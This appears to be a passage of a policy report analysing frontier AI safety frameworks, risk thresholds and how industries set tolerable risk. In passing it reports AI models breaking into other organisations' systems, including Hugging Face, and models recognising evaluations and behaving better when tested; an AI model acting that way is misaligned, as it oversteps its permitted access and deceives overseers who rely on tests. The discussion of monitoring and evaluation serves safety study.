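Häggström, a mathematician, finds the 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. If six more generations of models separate the present from an AI that nobody can stop, and all progress halts during each wait, the waits would delay that AI's arrival by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that risks destroying the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

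The measures also look small next to Amodei's own target. Gould and Bostock note that in September he argued an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. They estimate that the 14-day wait provides about a tenth of a year, and even the 60-day version about a third.

Amodei replies that the wait is only a "first small step", and that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also believes that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that a leading company that races also induces others to race, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. The GPT-2 case offers some support for both views, because a few groups followed OpenAI's example of caution while others replicated the model.

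Lifland takes a middle position. He welcomes the wait as practice for a longer one, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. On present evidence, the critics are right that the delays gain little time. But the training delay deserves credit for more than the 2–3 days, because better security and alignment work could make the next model less dangerous even if it arrives almost as soon.

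### Do they serve incumbents?

Other critics suspect self-interest. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), in the conservative Patriot Post, asks who would benefit most from the rules Amodei proposes. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have concluded that the delays would cost little, which fits the complaint that the delays are too small at least as well as it fits the suspicion of self-interest.

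Some of the proposed rules would help incumbents more than others. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators would cost a rich company a smaller share of its income than a new rival, although Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier. The waiting period, however, covers models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would hold back the leading company most and might give followers time to catch up. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have complied with the new law, whereas an incumbent seeking protection would more likely have asked for immunity.

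## What other AI developers and lawmakers copied

Amodei's argument for staying at the front depends partly on his belief that if a leading company behaves responsibly, others will follow. They might also copy its mistakes. Frontier safety frameworks are a good place to look for both kinds of copying, because a dozen developers have published one and several have publicly revised theirs.

### From one company's policy to law

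Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023, but the idea came from METR, the nonprofit that now reviews some of Anthropic's risk assessments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies listed are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI.

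All twelve policies describe protections for released models and some form of accountability, but only nine contain capability thresholds and only eight set conditions for halting development.

Lawmakers then made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. California's SB 53 requires them to publish and comply with a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also call for frameworks. The European code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

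These provisions leave the choice of threshold to the company. If every framework sets its thresholds too high, a developer can comply with the rules and still be unsafe. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". California's AI laws do define how severe a harm must be to count as a catastrophe, and Anthropic followed California in using the same figures in its draft federal bill.

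Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Some of the strongest promises may therefore be in documents that regulators can't enforce.

### Three bioweapon thresholds side by side

The biological weapons thresholds show how close the frameworks are. The table compares Anthropic's policy of May 2025 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the version of Google DeepMind's framework from September 2025:

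| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Novices with a "basic relevant technical background" | People with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Which weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Known biological or chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
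| Higher threshold | Substantial help for state programmes with moderate resources | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make one without people | None |

All three companies worry about attackers who lack expertise or resources, and none quantifies how much help is too much. Anthropic and OpenAI also share a two-step structure and describe the attacker in nearly the same way, but these similarities don't show who copied whom. OpenAI may have influenced Anthropic, because Anthropic defined its threshold in 2023 by a substantial increase in the risk of misuse and added the attacker's education later.

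The two companies also define the harm they want to prevent in almost the same way. Anthropic's 2023 policy and OpenAI's 2025 framework both refer to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, although OpenAI also counts grave injuries. xAI chose much lower figures of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Google's wording is the most interesting of the three because it uses expected harm, which combines probability with severity, as a risk tolerance should. But Google does not say how much expected harm counts as severe, so outsiders can't use the definition to predict what the company will do.

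### Twelve frameworks without a risk tolerance

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took the criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 25% if it covered the subject partially with few details, and 100% if it could hardly have been better. One researcher gave the first score, and two others checked it.

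Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that had adopted the best existing provision on every criterion:

| Area | Anthropic | Median company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 49% | 20% | 75% |
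| Safeguards and monitoring | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 34% | 18% | 54% |

Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries but does not say what probability of it would be acceptable. No company described how it would choose a tolerance, either.

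The scores are low partly because the researchers used criteria that they call aspirational. They also scored documents rather than behaviour, and gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to be useful. Their rankings differ from those of other groups. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. But the finding about risk tolerance depends little on fine judgements, because readers can check that none of the twelve policies states an acceptable probability of disaster.

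### Copying or common causes?

Neither Anthropic's policy nor the eleven that came after it included a risk tolerance. The later policies appear to have inherited this error, but the companies could also have made it independently.

OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

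The companies also shared advisers and met in the same forums. METR proposed the format, and every signatory of the Seoul commitments agreed to much the same thing. OpenAI takes advice from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes itself as "informed by the broader conversation" about such frameworks.

An unusual detail shared by two frameworks is better evidence of copying than a sensible one, because developers can reach the same sensible choice independently. The closest example in these frameworks is a number used by NAVER, a South Korean internet company. NAVER (2024) said it would reassess its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, with computing power as a possible indicator. Anthropic's 2023 policy also contained a three-month interval and a factor of six, but Anthropic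 tested at every fourfold rise in effective compute and used the factor of six as a safety buffer.

No document shows that NAVER got its numbers from Anthropic. If it did, it turned a safety margin into a testing interval. By the earlier formula, a sixfold buffer with a sixfold testing interval leaves a smallest margin of 6 ÷ 6 = 1, which means no margin. NAVER still had its rule after Anthropic dropped the buffer. Stelling and colleagues gave NAVER 90% for specifying how often it would test. NAVER has since published a second version of its framework.

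The missing risk tolerance is harder to explain by copying. Companies that copied Anthropic's whole policy would also have copied its strengths, and they did not. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for carrying out its policy, but the median score on that criterion was zero. Nine of the twelve companies also scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. That gap clearly did not come from Anthropic, because OpenAI's first framework had included a dedicated programme for this, which later disappeared.

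Scientific limits are only part of the explanation. They prevent companies from proving that their safeguards keep the risk below one in a million. But no company even says whether one in a million is its aim, which is a value judgement and needs no measurement. Scientific limits can't explain the wide gap in governance either, since banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors.

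A shared incentive seems more likely. A company that publishes an acceptable number of deaths invites lawsuits and ridicule. One news site joked that Anthropic's draft bill permitted 49 deaths. G42 had help from SaferAI, one of the strongest advocates of explicit risk tolerances, and still scored poorly on defining one. It presumably knew about the idea and left it out, although SaferAI may have advised on other things.

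Early drafts and minutes could help separate these explanations by showing whether a company had considered a number and rejected it. A framework from a developer outside these forums could also help. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study. If such a company wrote one independently and also left out a risk tolerance, common incentives would be the better explanation. The most informative test would be for Anthropic to publish a probability. If others did the same within a few months, its earlier omission had probably influenced them too.

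### How marginal risk can drift

Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones have spread in much the same way. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a very narrow one, for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the clause in the policy's second version, in October 2024, to say that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

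OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind's framework had no such clause until September 2025, when a new version allowed the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model could fall below the threshold if a rival's model were equally dangerous.

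These clauses make sense when a dangerous model is already available to everyone, because holding back an equivalent one protects nobody. But small increases in risk can add up across companies, just as they can across one company's releases.

Suppose that company A accepts a 1% chance per year of a certain catastrophe. Each later company accepts 10% more risk than the one before and describes the increase as small:

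risk accepted after *n* steps = 1% × 1.1ⁿ

| Company | Risk accepted per year | More than the previous company | More than company A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00% | – | – |
| B | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| D | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| E | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| F | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |

After five steps, the accepted risk is 61% higher, although no company has exceeded the previous norm by more than 10%. If attackers use whichever model is least protected, the risk to the public is company F's 1.61%. If the risks are independent, for example because each company might lose control of its own model, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 7.5%, compared with 5.9% if all six companies had stayed at 1%.

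OpenAI's clause has three conditions meant to prevent this. Lowering its safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. If every company followed the last condition, the chain in the table could not start, because company B could not use company A as a reason to be less careful than A. But one reckless company without such a rule could still lead the others to accept more risk. If it accepted a 5% risk, OpenAI could move most of the way towards 5% and still be the more careful of the two. The first condition might prevent that, depending on what "meaningfully" means.

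A fixed baseline is a better protection because a rival's release can't change whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI judges whether a model helps novices make weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A rival's release can only change what the company does next, and the clauses apply at that stage.

Stelling and colleagues warn that clauses tying a company's safety standards to those of its competitors could weaken safeguards across the industry. They found no case in which a company had invoked such a clause, so this danger is plausible but has not been shown to have occurred.

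### The retreat of February 2026

Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could loosen them if competitors did not match them. Since February 2026, it has started with less strict ones and promised to go further only if others do or if it has a clear lead. For example, it had committed to protecting its most capable future models from theft by state-backed hackers, but now recommends this for the whole industry instead.

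Besides competition, Anthropic gave two practical reasons. The first was that some of the measures it had envisaged might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

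Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but they came to see it more favourably. They noted that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the promise and then relied on the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They thought it better to admit this openly and publish more information. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

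They were still worried that other companies would use the change as an "excuse" to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. In the nine months since, the main rivals have mostly gone the other way:

- **Google DeepMind** revised its framework in April. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it now tracks some risks before they reach its critical thresholds. It also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups.
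- **Meta** has published its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers loss of control over AI systems. METR's December 2025 survey had listed only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks for Meta.
- **OpenAI** said in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, but in August it announced that it was rewriting it.

The clearest examples of weakening came from xAI, before Anthropic's retreat. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework, dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and removed specific capability thresholds from its draft. Its Grok 4 model, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

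Google weakened its framework that September. It replaced its example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, twice the 2020–2024 rate, with the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but Stelling and colleagues found several of them less precise. They criticised both companies for not explaining their changes clearly, and contrasted this with Anthropic's long public explanation of its retreat.

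This timing is evidence against the simple explanation that the leader weakened its safety commitments and everyone else followed. Anthropic could still have influenced other developers, since it had already broadened its escape clause in 2024. New laws may also have made it harder for companies to weaken their commitments in 2026 than a year earlier.

OpenAI's rewrite is the hardest case to judge. Its 2025 framework was stricter than Anthropic's current policy in one respect. OpenAI promised that if a model reached a "critical" level of ability, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

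Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of Astra's training and put its largest training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that samples every piece of text a model produces and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, and it is now compulsory when OpenAI trains its most capable models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

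The company had always expected to update its framework before a model reached the critical level, but it began the rewrite only when a model might already have reached it. By September, independent testers were publishing results for GPT-6 Astra. A company that rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it may be correcting a real mistake, but outsiders have good reason to be suspicious. They had the same reason when Anthropic reworded its second bioweapons threshold in May.

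### Followers that improved on the leader

Several companies wrote better rules than Anthropic's in particular areas. OpenAI has a standing committee that reviews risks, and its board can reverse management's decisions. OpenAI scored 90% for each, compared with 10% and 25% for Anthropic. G42 promised annual external audits. Google DeepMind stated the security level each of its thresholds required and why, while Anthropic had left its requirements for more advanced models undefined. xAI described five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which a model might help, a more detailed account of how the harm would happen than any other company had published.

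On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues considered leaders in AI capability. But ambitious promises may be easy for these companies to make, because a developer whose models are years from crossing a threshold won't soon have to do what it promised to do at that point.

Others rejected part of the approach. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, declined to cover nuclear weapons or AI systems that replicate themselves because it considered research on these dangers immature. It focused instead on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. This protects against existing problems, but a company that waits for mature evidence will have no threshold ready for a new hazard.

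Other developers sometimes changed their policies before Anthropic did. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating radiological and nuclear weapons as one of its main risk categories, partly because the materials are hard to get. Anthropic dropped them from its own policy ten months later. It may have followed OpenAI, or the two companies may have reached the same decision separately.

### The race to the top

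Anthropic's theory of influence, which it calls a "race to the top," is that competition can push companies to improve their safeguards as well as to cut corners. As examples, the company cites the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the laws that followed, and rivals' adoption of filters that block help with biological weapons.

Amodei thinks responsible practices spread partly through hiring. He says many people have joined Anthropic because of such a practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. In his view, the race works best when the responsible company is in the lead, but it still works to some extent when it isn't.

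This mechanism is believable because AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but Amodei's account is thin evidence. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. He also has an obvious interest in the conclusion, since it justifies building the technology he considers dangerous.

The scoring study gives mixed evidence of a race to the top. Twelve companies published frameworks in about two years, and the Seoul commitments show that the practice spread well beyond Anthropic's closest competitors. But a strong race to the top should also spread the best practices, and the median company scored only a third of what the best existing provisions would have earned. For example, Anthropic promised not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Such a promise should attract recruits, but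 no other company had put it in its framework, although some may have made it elsewhere.

Mowshowitz objects that a leader that races makes others race too. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic. Williams and Freund argue more narrowly that if companies can't be safe unless their competitors are too, as Anthropic now says, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They wrote this in March 2026, and in November Amodei partly addressed their criticism with his proposals for a law.

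A recent case shows how hard it is to give credit for good practice. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. This could be the race to the top working within two months. But the White House had called for similar steps across the industry in the meantime, and OpenAI had its own reasons to let outsiders in after spending the summer dealing with agents that broke into other organisations' systems.

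## Ways to calibrate a threshold without an outside reference

Embedded evaluators can check whether a company has kept to its threshold, but somebody still has to choose the threshold. The organisations in the earlier cases chose theirs in several ways, each of which depended on conditions that an AI developer may not have. The table compares these methods for two hazards: misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, and loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own goals and people can't stop it.

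| Method | Used for | Works only if | AI misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound the hazard from known science | Atmospheric ignition | A known law covers the worst case | Rarely, because attackers look for ways round any limit | No, because no theory predicts what a new model will do |
| Compare with background deaths | Accidental nuclear explosions | People would accept the new risk as readily as the old one | Suggests a tolerance, but people may reject it | The same, and extinction has no background rate |
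| Borrow another industry's number | Most industrial safety limits | The units, the people exposed and the benefits are comparable | Mostly no | Mostly no |
| Divide a safe level by a factor | First doses of new drugs | Someone has measured a safe level, and danger grows smoothly above it | Partly, because trials can roughly measure help to novices | No, because a weak model's good behaviour may not carry over |
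| Expose people in stages | Drug trials, Apollo, GPT-2 | Harm shows before the next stage, and stopping limits it | Yes for common misuse, no for rare attacks | Only if the model misbehaves early and visibly |
| Treat the threshold as crossed unless tests rule it out | Claude Opus 4 | An adequate safeguard exists at a bearable cost | Largely yes | Doubtful |
| Ask outsiders to review | 1954 polio trial, METR's reviews | Reviewers have access, time and independence | Partly | Partly, but often too late |

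A developer can get an idea of how much harm to tolerate by looking at background death rates and limits used in other fields. It can then use scientific evidence and safety factors to relate that harm to something it can measure. Staged exposure, precaution and outside review are procedures for acting under uncertainty, and a company can follow all of them without deciding how much harm to tolerate.

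### What the methods need from the hazard

A calculation like Konopinski's needs a law that holds regardless of what people do. AI has a few limits of this kind. For example, a model can't supply enriched uranium. Models were also once limited by their own weakness, since a model that loses track of a task after ten minutes can't run a campaign of sabotage. Better models have removed much of that protection, and no law of nature limits how cleverly someone can word a request. There is even less basis for calculating the risk of loss of control. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the research centre GovAI, point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that researchers poorly understand how AI systems work and why they fail.

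A safety factor starts from a level that experience has shown to be safe. AI developers have a rough equivalent in the most capable public model that has not caused a catastrophe. But a drug company starts at a tenth of its safe dose, while an AI developer wants every new model to be more capable than the last safe one. At best, a factor could limit the size of each step, as in a drug trial. That would require a scale on which equal steps mean roughly equal danger. Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer was an attempt at one. A dangerous model may also have an ability that its safe predecessor lacked entirely, and then no factor would help, as with TGN1412.

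A staged release would probably reveal spam or fraud among the first few thousand users. A biological weapon might take several years to develop, so a few months without an incident are weak evidence that nobody is using the model to make one. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not once a thief has copied the weights. For loss of control, the first stage is the developer's internal use, and the worst harm may begin there.

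Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 was easier to satisfy because it didn't require a probability estimate. It had only two conditions. The tests had to clear weaker models, so that the rule didn't apply to every model, and there had to be a suitable safeguard that the company would pay for even if it later proved unnecessary. Both conditions held for ASL-3. The second may not hold for loss of control, because no developer has shown that it can contain a system much more capable than today's. Without a suitable safeguard, the rule would require Anthropic to stop, and the company has withdrawn its unconditional promise to do that.

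Outside reviewers can catch mistakes in any of these methods if they see the evidence in time. METR's verdict on Anthropic's models took months, and METR had no power to delay a release. Reviewers can report that a risk is about 1 in 1,000, but someone else has to set the limit they judge it against.

### Why one in a billion does not transfer

Koessler and colleagues informally reviewed several industries and found that most regulators appear to have copied limits already in use elsewhere. An AI developer looking for a limit to copy would soon find aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

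According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators derived this figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share:

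1 in 1,000,000 × 10% = 1 in 10 million for all systems

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion for each failure

American regulators adopted the approach in 1982, and the values have not changed since. The FAA justifies keeping them by citing aircraft's safety record in service. The industry inherited a rough assumption that turned out well, and it could check the result against flight records.

The limit applies to each kind of failure separately. Campos and colleagues treat it as the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents and convert it to one per 114,155 years of flying. Regulators assumed 100 kinds of failure, so the limit permits one catastrophic accident from all systems combined about every 1,142 years of flying. The FAA says its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

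AI has no equivalent of a flight hour. If a company chose the conversation as its unit and its models held a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would permit one a day. The FAA also uses its one-in-a-billion limit only for hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as a part with a known failure rate, and an attacker who reads about a weakness in a safeguard has no such rate.

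The number comes with a rule that would transfer better, which is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. A developer can look for single points of failure without estimating probabilities. An example is the software flag that disabled Anthropic's weapons filters for contractors.

### The British nuclear limits

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two levels of risk for accidents at British nuclear sites. It considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable, and its inspectors normally seek no further improvements when the risk is below 1 in a million a year. Operators must reduce any risk between the two levels as far as is reasonably practicable. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the levels guide inspectors and have no legal status of their own.

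Both figures refer to the chance that a particular person dies from an accident at one site. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated the industry, explained the thinking to the public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) through comparisons with everyday risks. Each year in Britain, traffic killed more than 5,000 people, or roughly 1 in 10,000, and gas fires and explosions at home killed about 1 in a million.

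A limit on individual risk suits a power station, because the people who live nearby face most of the risk, but an engineered pandemic could reach anyone. If AI exposed all 8 billion people to an annual risk of death of one in a million, it would kill an average of 8,000 people a year. At 1 in 10,000, it would kill an average of 800,000 a year, so an event that killed 10 million people could happen every 12 or 13 years on average without breaching the limit.

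Regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, often called societal limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that found enormous differences between them:

| Limit | What it covers | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear sites | 100 or more deaths from accidents at one site | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
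| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

For the same number of deaths, the British transport limits are 100,000 times looser than the Swiss ones. A company that can choose which industry to copy could justify almost any number. Specialists have trouble with these limits too. Risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues titled a paper on them *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

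Some regulators set thresholds by comparison with an existing system or another industry. Ziosi and colleagues note that European transport rules require a new system to add no more risk than the best existing one. A first mover has no existing system to compare with. Maritime regulators worked out from aviation how much economic benefit justifies one death, measuring the benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

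### A hypothetical limit for AI

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI-enabled catastrophe would kill 10 million people, that society would tolerate an average of 500 deaths a year from such events, and that five developers contribute equally to the risk. The Army's method of dividing tolerated deaths by deaths per event gives:

500 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 20,000 a year for the whole industry

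1 in 20,000 ÷ 5 = 1 in 100,000 a year for each developer

Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on choices that no measurement can settle:

| Input changed | Whole industry, per year | Each developer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million deaths per event | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 billion deaths (everyone) | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 80 million |
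| 50 tolerated deaths a year | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in a million |
| 24,000 tolerated deaths a year | about 1 in 420 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| 20 developers | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

Weather killed about 500 Americans a year in the 1950s, and the same rate across today's world population would be about 24,000 deaths a year. Counting deaths worldwide instead of only American deaths therefore makes the limit 48 times looser, even though the background risk is the same. The row for extinction counts only people alive now, so anyone who also cares about future generations would want a stricter limit.

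Whether the original figures are acceptable depends on which borrowed limit one applies. The whole industry would expose each person on earth to a 1 in 16 million risk of death per year, one-sixteenth of the level below which ONR's inspectors generally stop pursuing a risk. But each developer's limit of 1 in 100,000 is the same as ONR's upper limit for an accident that kills 100 people, and the AI event would kill 100,000 times as many. To match that nuclear limit in expected deaths, a developer would have to keep its risk below 1 in 10 billion a year.

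The developer's limit also has to cover all routes to catastrophe combined. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which barely changed the total. If an AI developer applied its whole allowance of 1 in 100,000 separately to each of ten routes, it would accept nearly ten times the intended risk.

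Even a clear limit would be hard to apply, because Anthropic's own risk estimates span such a wide range. Its August estimate for new chemical and biological weapons ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, while the hypothetical limit for one developer is 1 in 10,000 per decade. If Anthropic's range describes the risk from its own models, that risk could be anywhere from half the limit to 200 times the limit.

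### Could a test show that a model meets the limit?

A developer couldn't directly test whether the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000, because it would need about 300,000 years of operation without one to be 95% confident. It would instead have to split the risk into steps and test as many of them as it could.

Suppose that ten capable groups a year try to use a developer's model for a mass attack, and that each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million people if the model helped freely. The risk without safeguards is then about 1 in 100 a year, and:

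required share of attempts stopped = 1 − (1 in 100,000 ÷ 1 in 100) = 99.9%

About 3,000 realistic attempts without a success would support that figure, which would take a large but feasible testing programme. The other two inputs are guesses. If there are really 100 such groups, the risk is ten times the limit even though the safeguard has passed its test.

The 3,000 attempts also have to resemble what attackers will do. Attackers learn from one another, so if someone finds a way through on the 3,001st attempt, every later attempt may succeed until the developer notices.

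Another obstacle is that AI developers replace their best models within months. Evidence about an old model applies to its replacement only where the two behave alike, and developers build new models to do things the old ones couldn't. Nuclear sites last much longer, so ONR expects British operators to look at least ten years ahead when they review a site's safety.

In tests for loss of control, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which a bomb or vaccine cannot do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes "evaluation deception" one of its three case studies because it cuts across other risks. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean results are informative, and they support a limit of 1 in 100 instead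 of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the results show nothing about how it behaves in real use.

Tests can show that a model misses the limit much more convincingly than they can show that it meets it. If a safeguard lets through 50 of 3,000 attempts, for example, its block rate is clearly below the 99.9% the developer was relying on.

### Stating a number that nobody can verify

Several researchers still want a numerical tolerance. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process, and that until then developers should state their own, consult the public and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. Those norms differ by a factor of 100,000, so the last condition limits developers less than it seems to.

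Under Koessler and colleagues' proposal, a company would choose a risk limit, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and use the result to help set its capability threshold. Everyday decisions would depend mainly on the capability threshold, because developers can test abilities more reliably than they can estimate risks. An estimate above the risk limit might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but it wouldn't automatically block the model. The approach could loosen some thresholds and tighten others, because companies focus more on whether a model could cause a disaster than on how likely that is.

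Critics object that nobody can estimate these probabilities, so a number would make a guess look like a measurement. Raman and colleagues, who favour thresholds with wide safety margins, accept that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may only be very broad ranges. A numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates, like NASA's estimate for the Shuttle's boosters. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release. This would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the result.

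The main argument for stating a probability is that companies already decide how much risk to accept, even when they don't say so. A company that releases a model may be accepting an extra 0.01% chance that someone acquires a biological weapon, whether or not anyone there has calculated it. Leaving the probability unstated can also mislead readers. When Anthropic calls a risk "very low", one reader may think of 1 in 1,000 and another of 1 in a billion.

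This reply is stronger for the tolerance than for the estimate. A company can say that it will accept no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe without measuring anything, and a limit on record is harder to change after an awkward result. Stating limits in the same units would also show whether the company tolerates far more risk from cyberattacks than from biology. Claiming to have met the limit does require evidence, so a company that makes this claim should publish the full range of its estimates and the guesses behind them. Developers have barely begun to quantify their tolerance for risk. Stelling and colleagues gave one framework a score of 10% for partly quantifying its risk tolerance, and only because the company hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks.

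Few experts want companies to choose thresholds alone. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest score. The statement that governments alone should set them scored −0.42. The experts were less sure whether thresholds should be quantitative, and nearly a third neither agreed nor disagreed. In a public consultation alongside the survey, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The survey didn't include a direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may overstate support for them.

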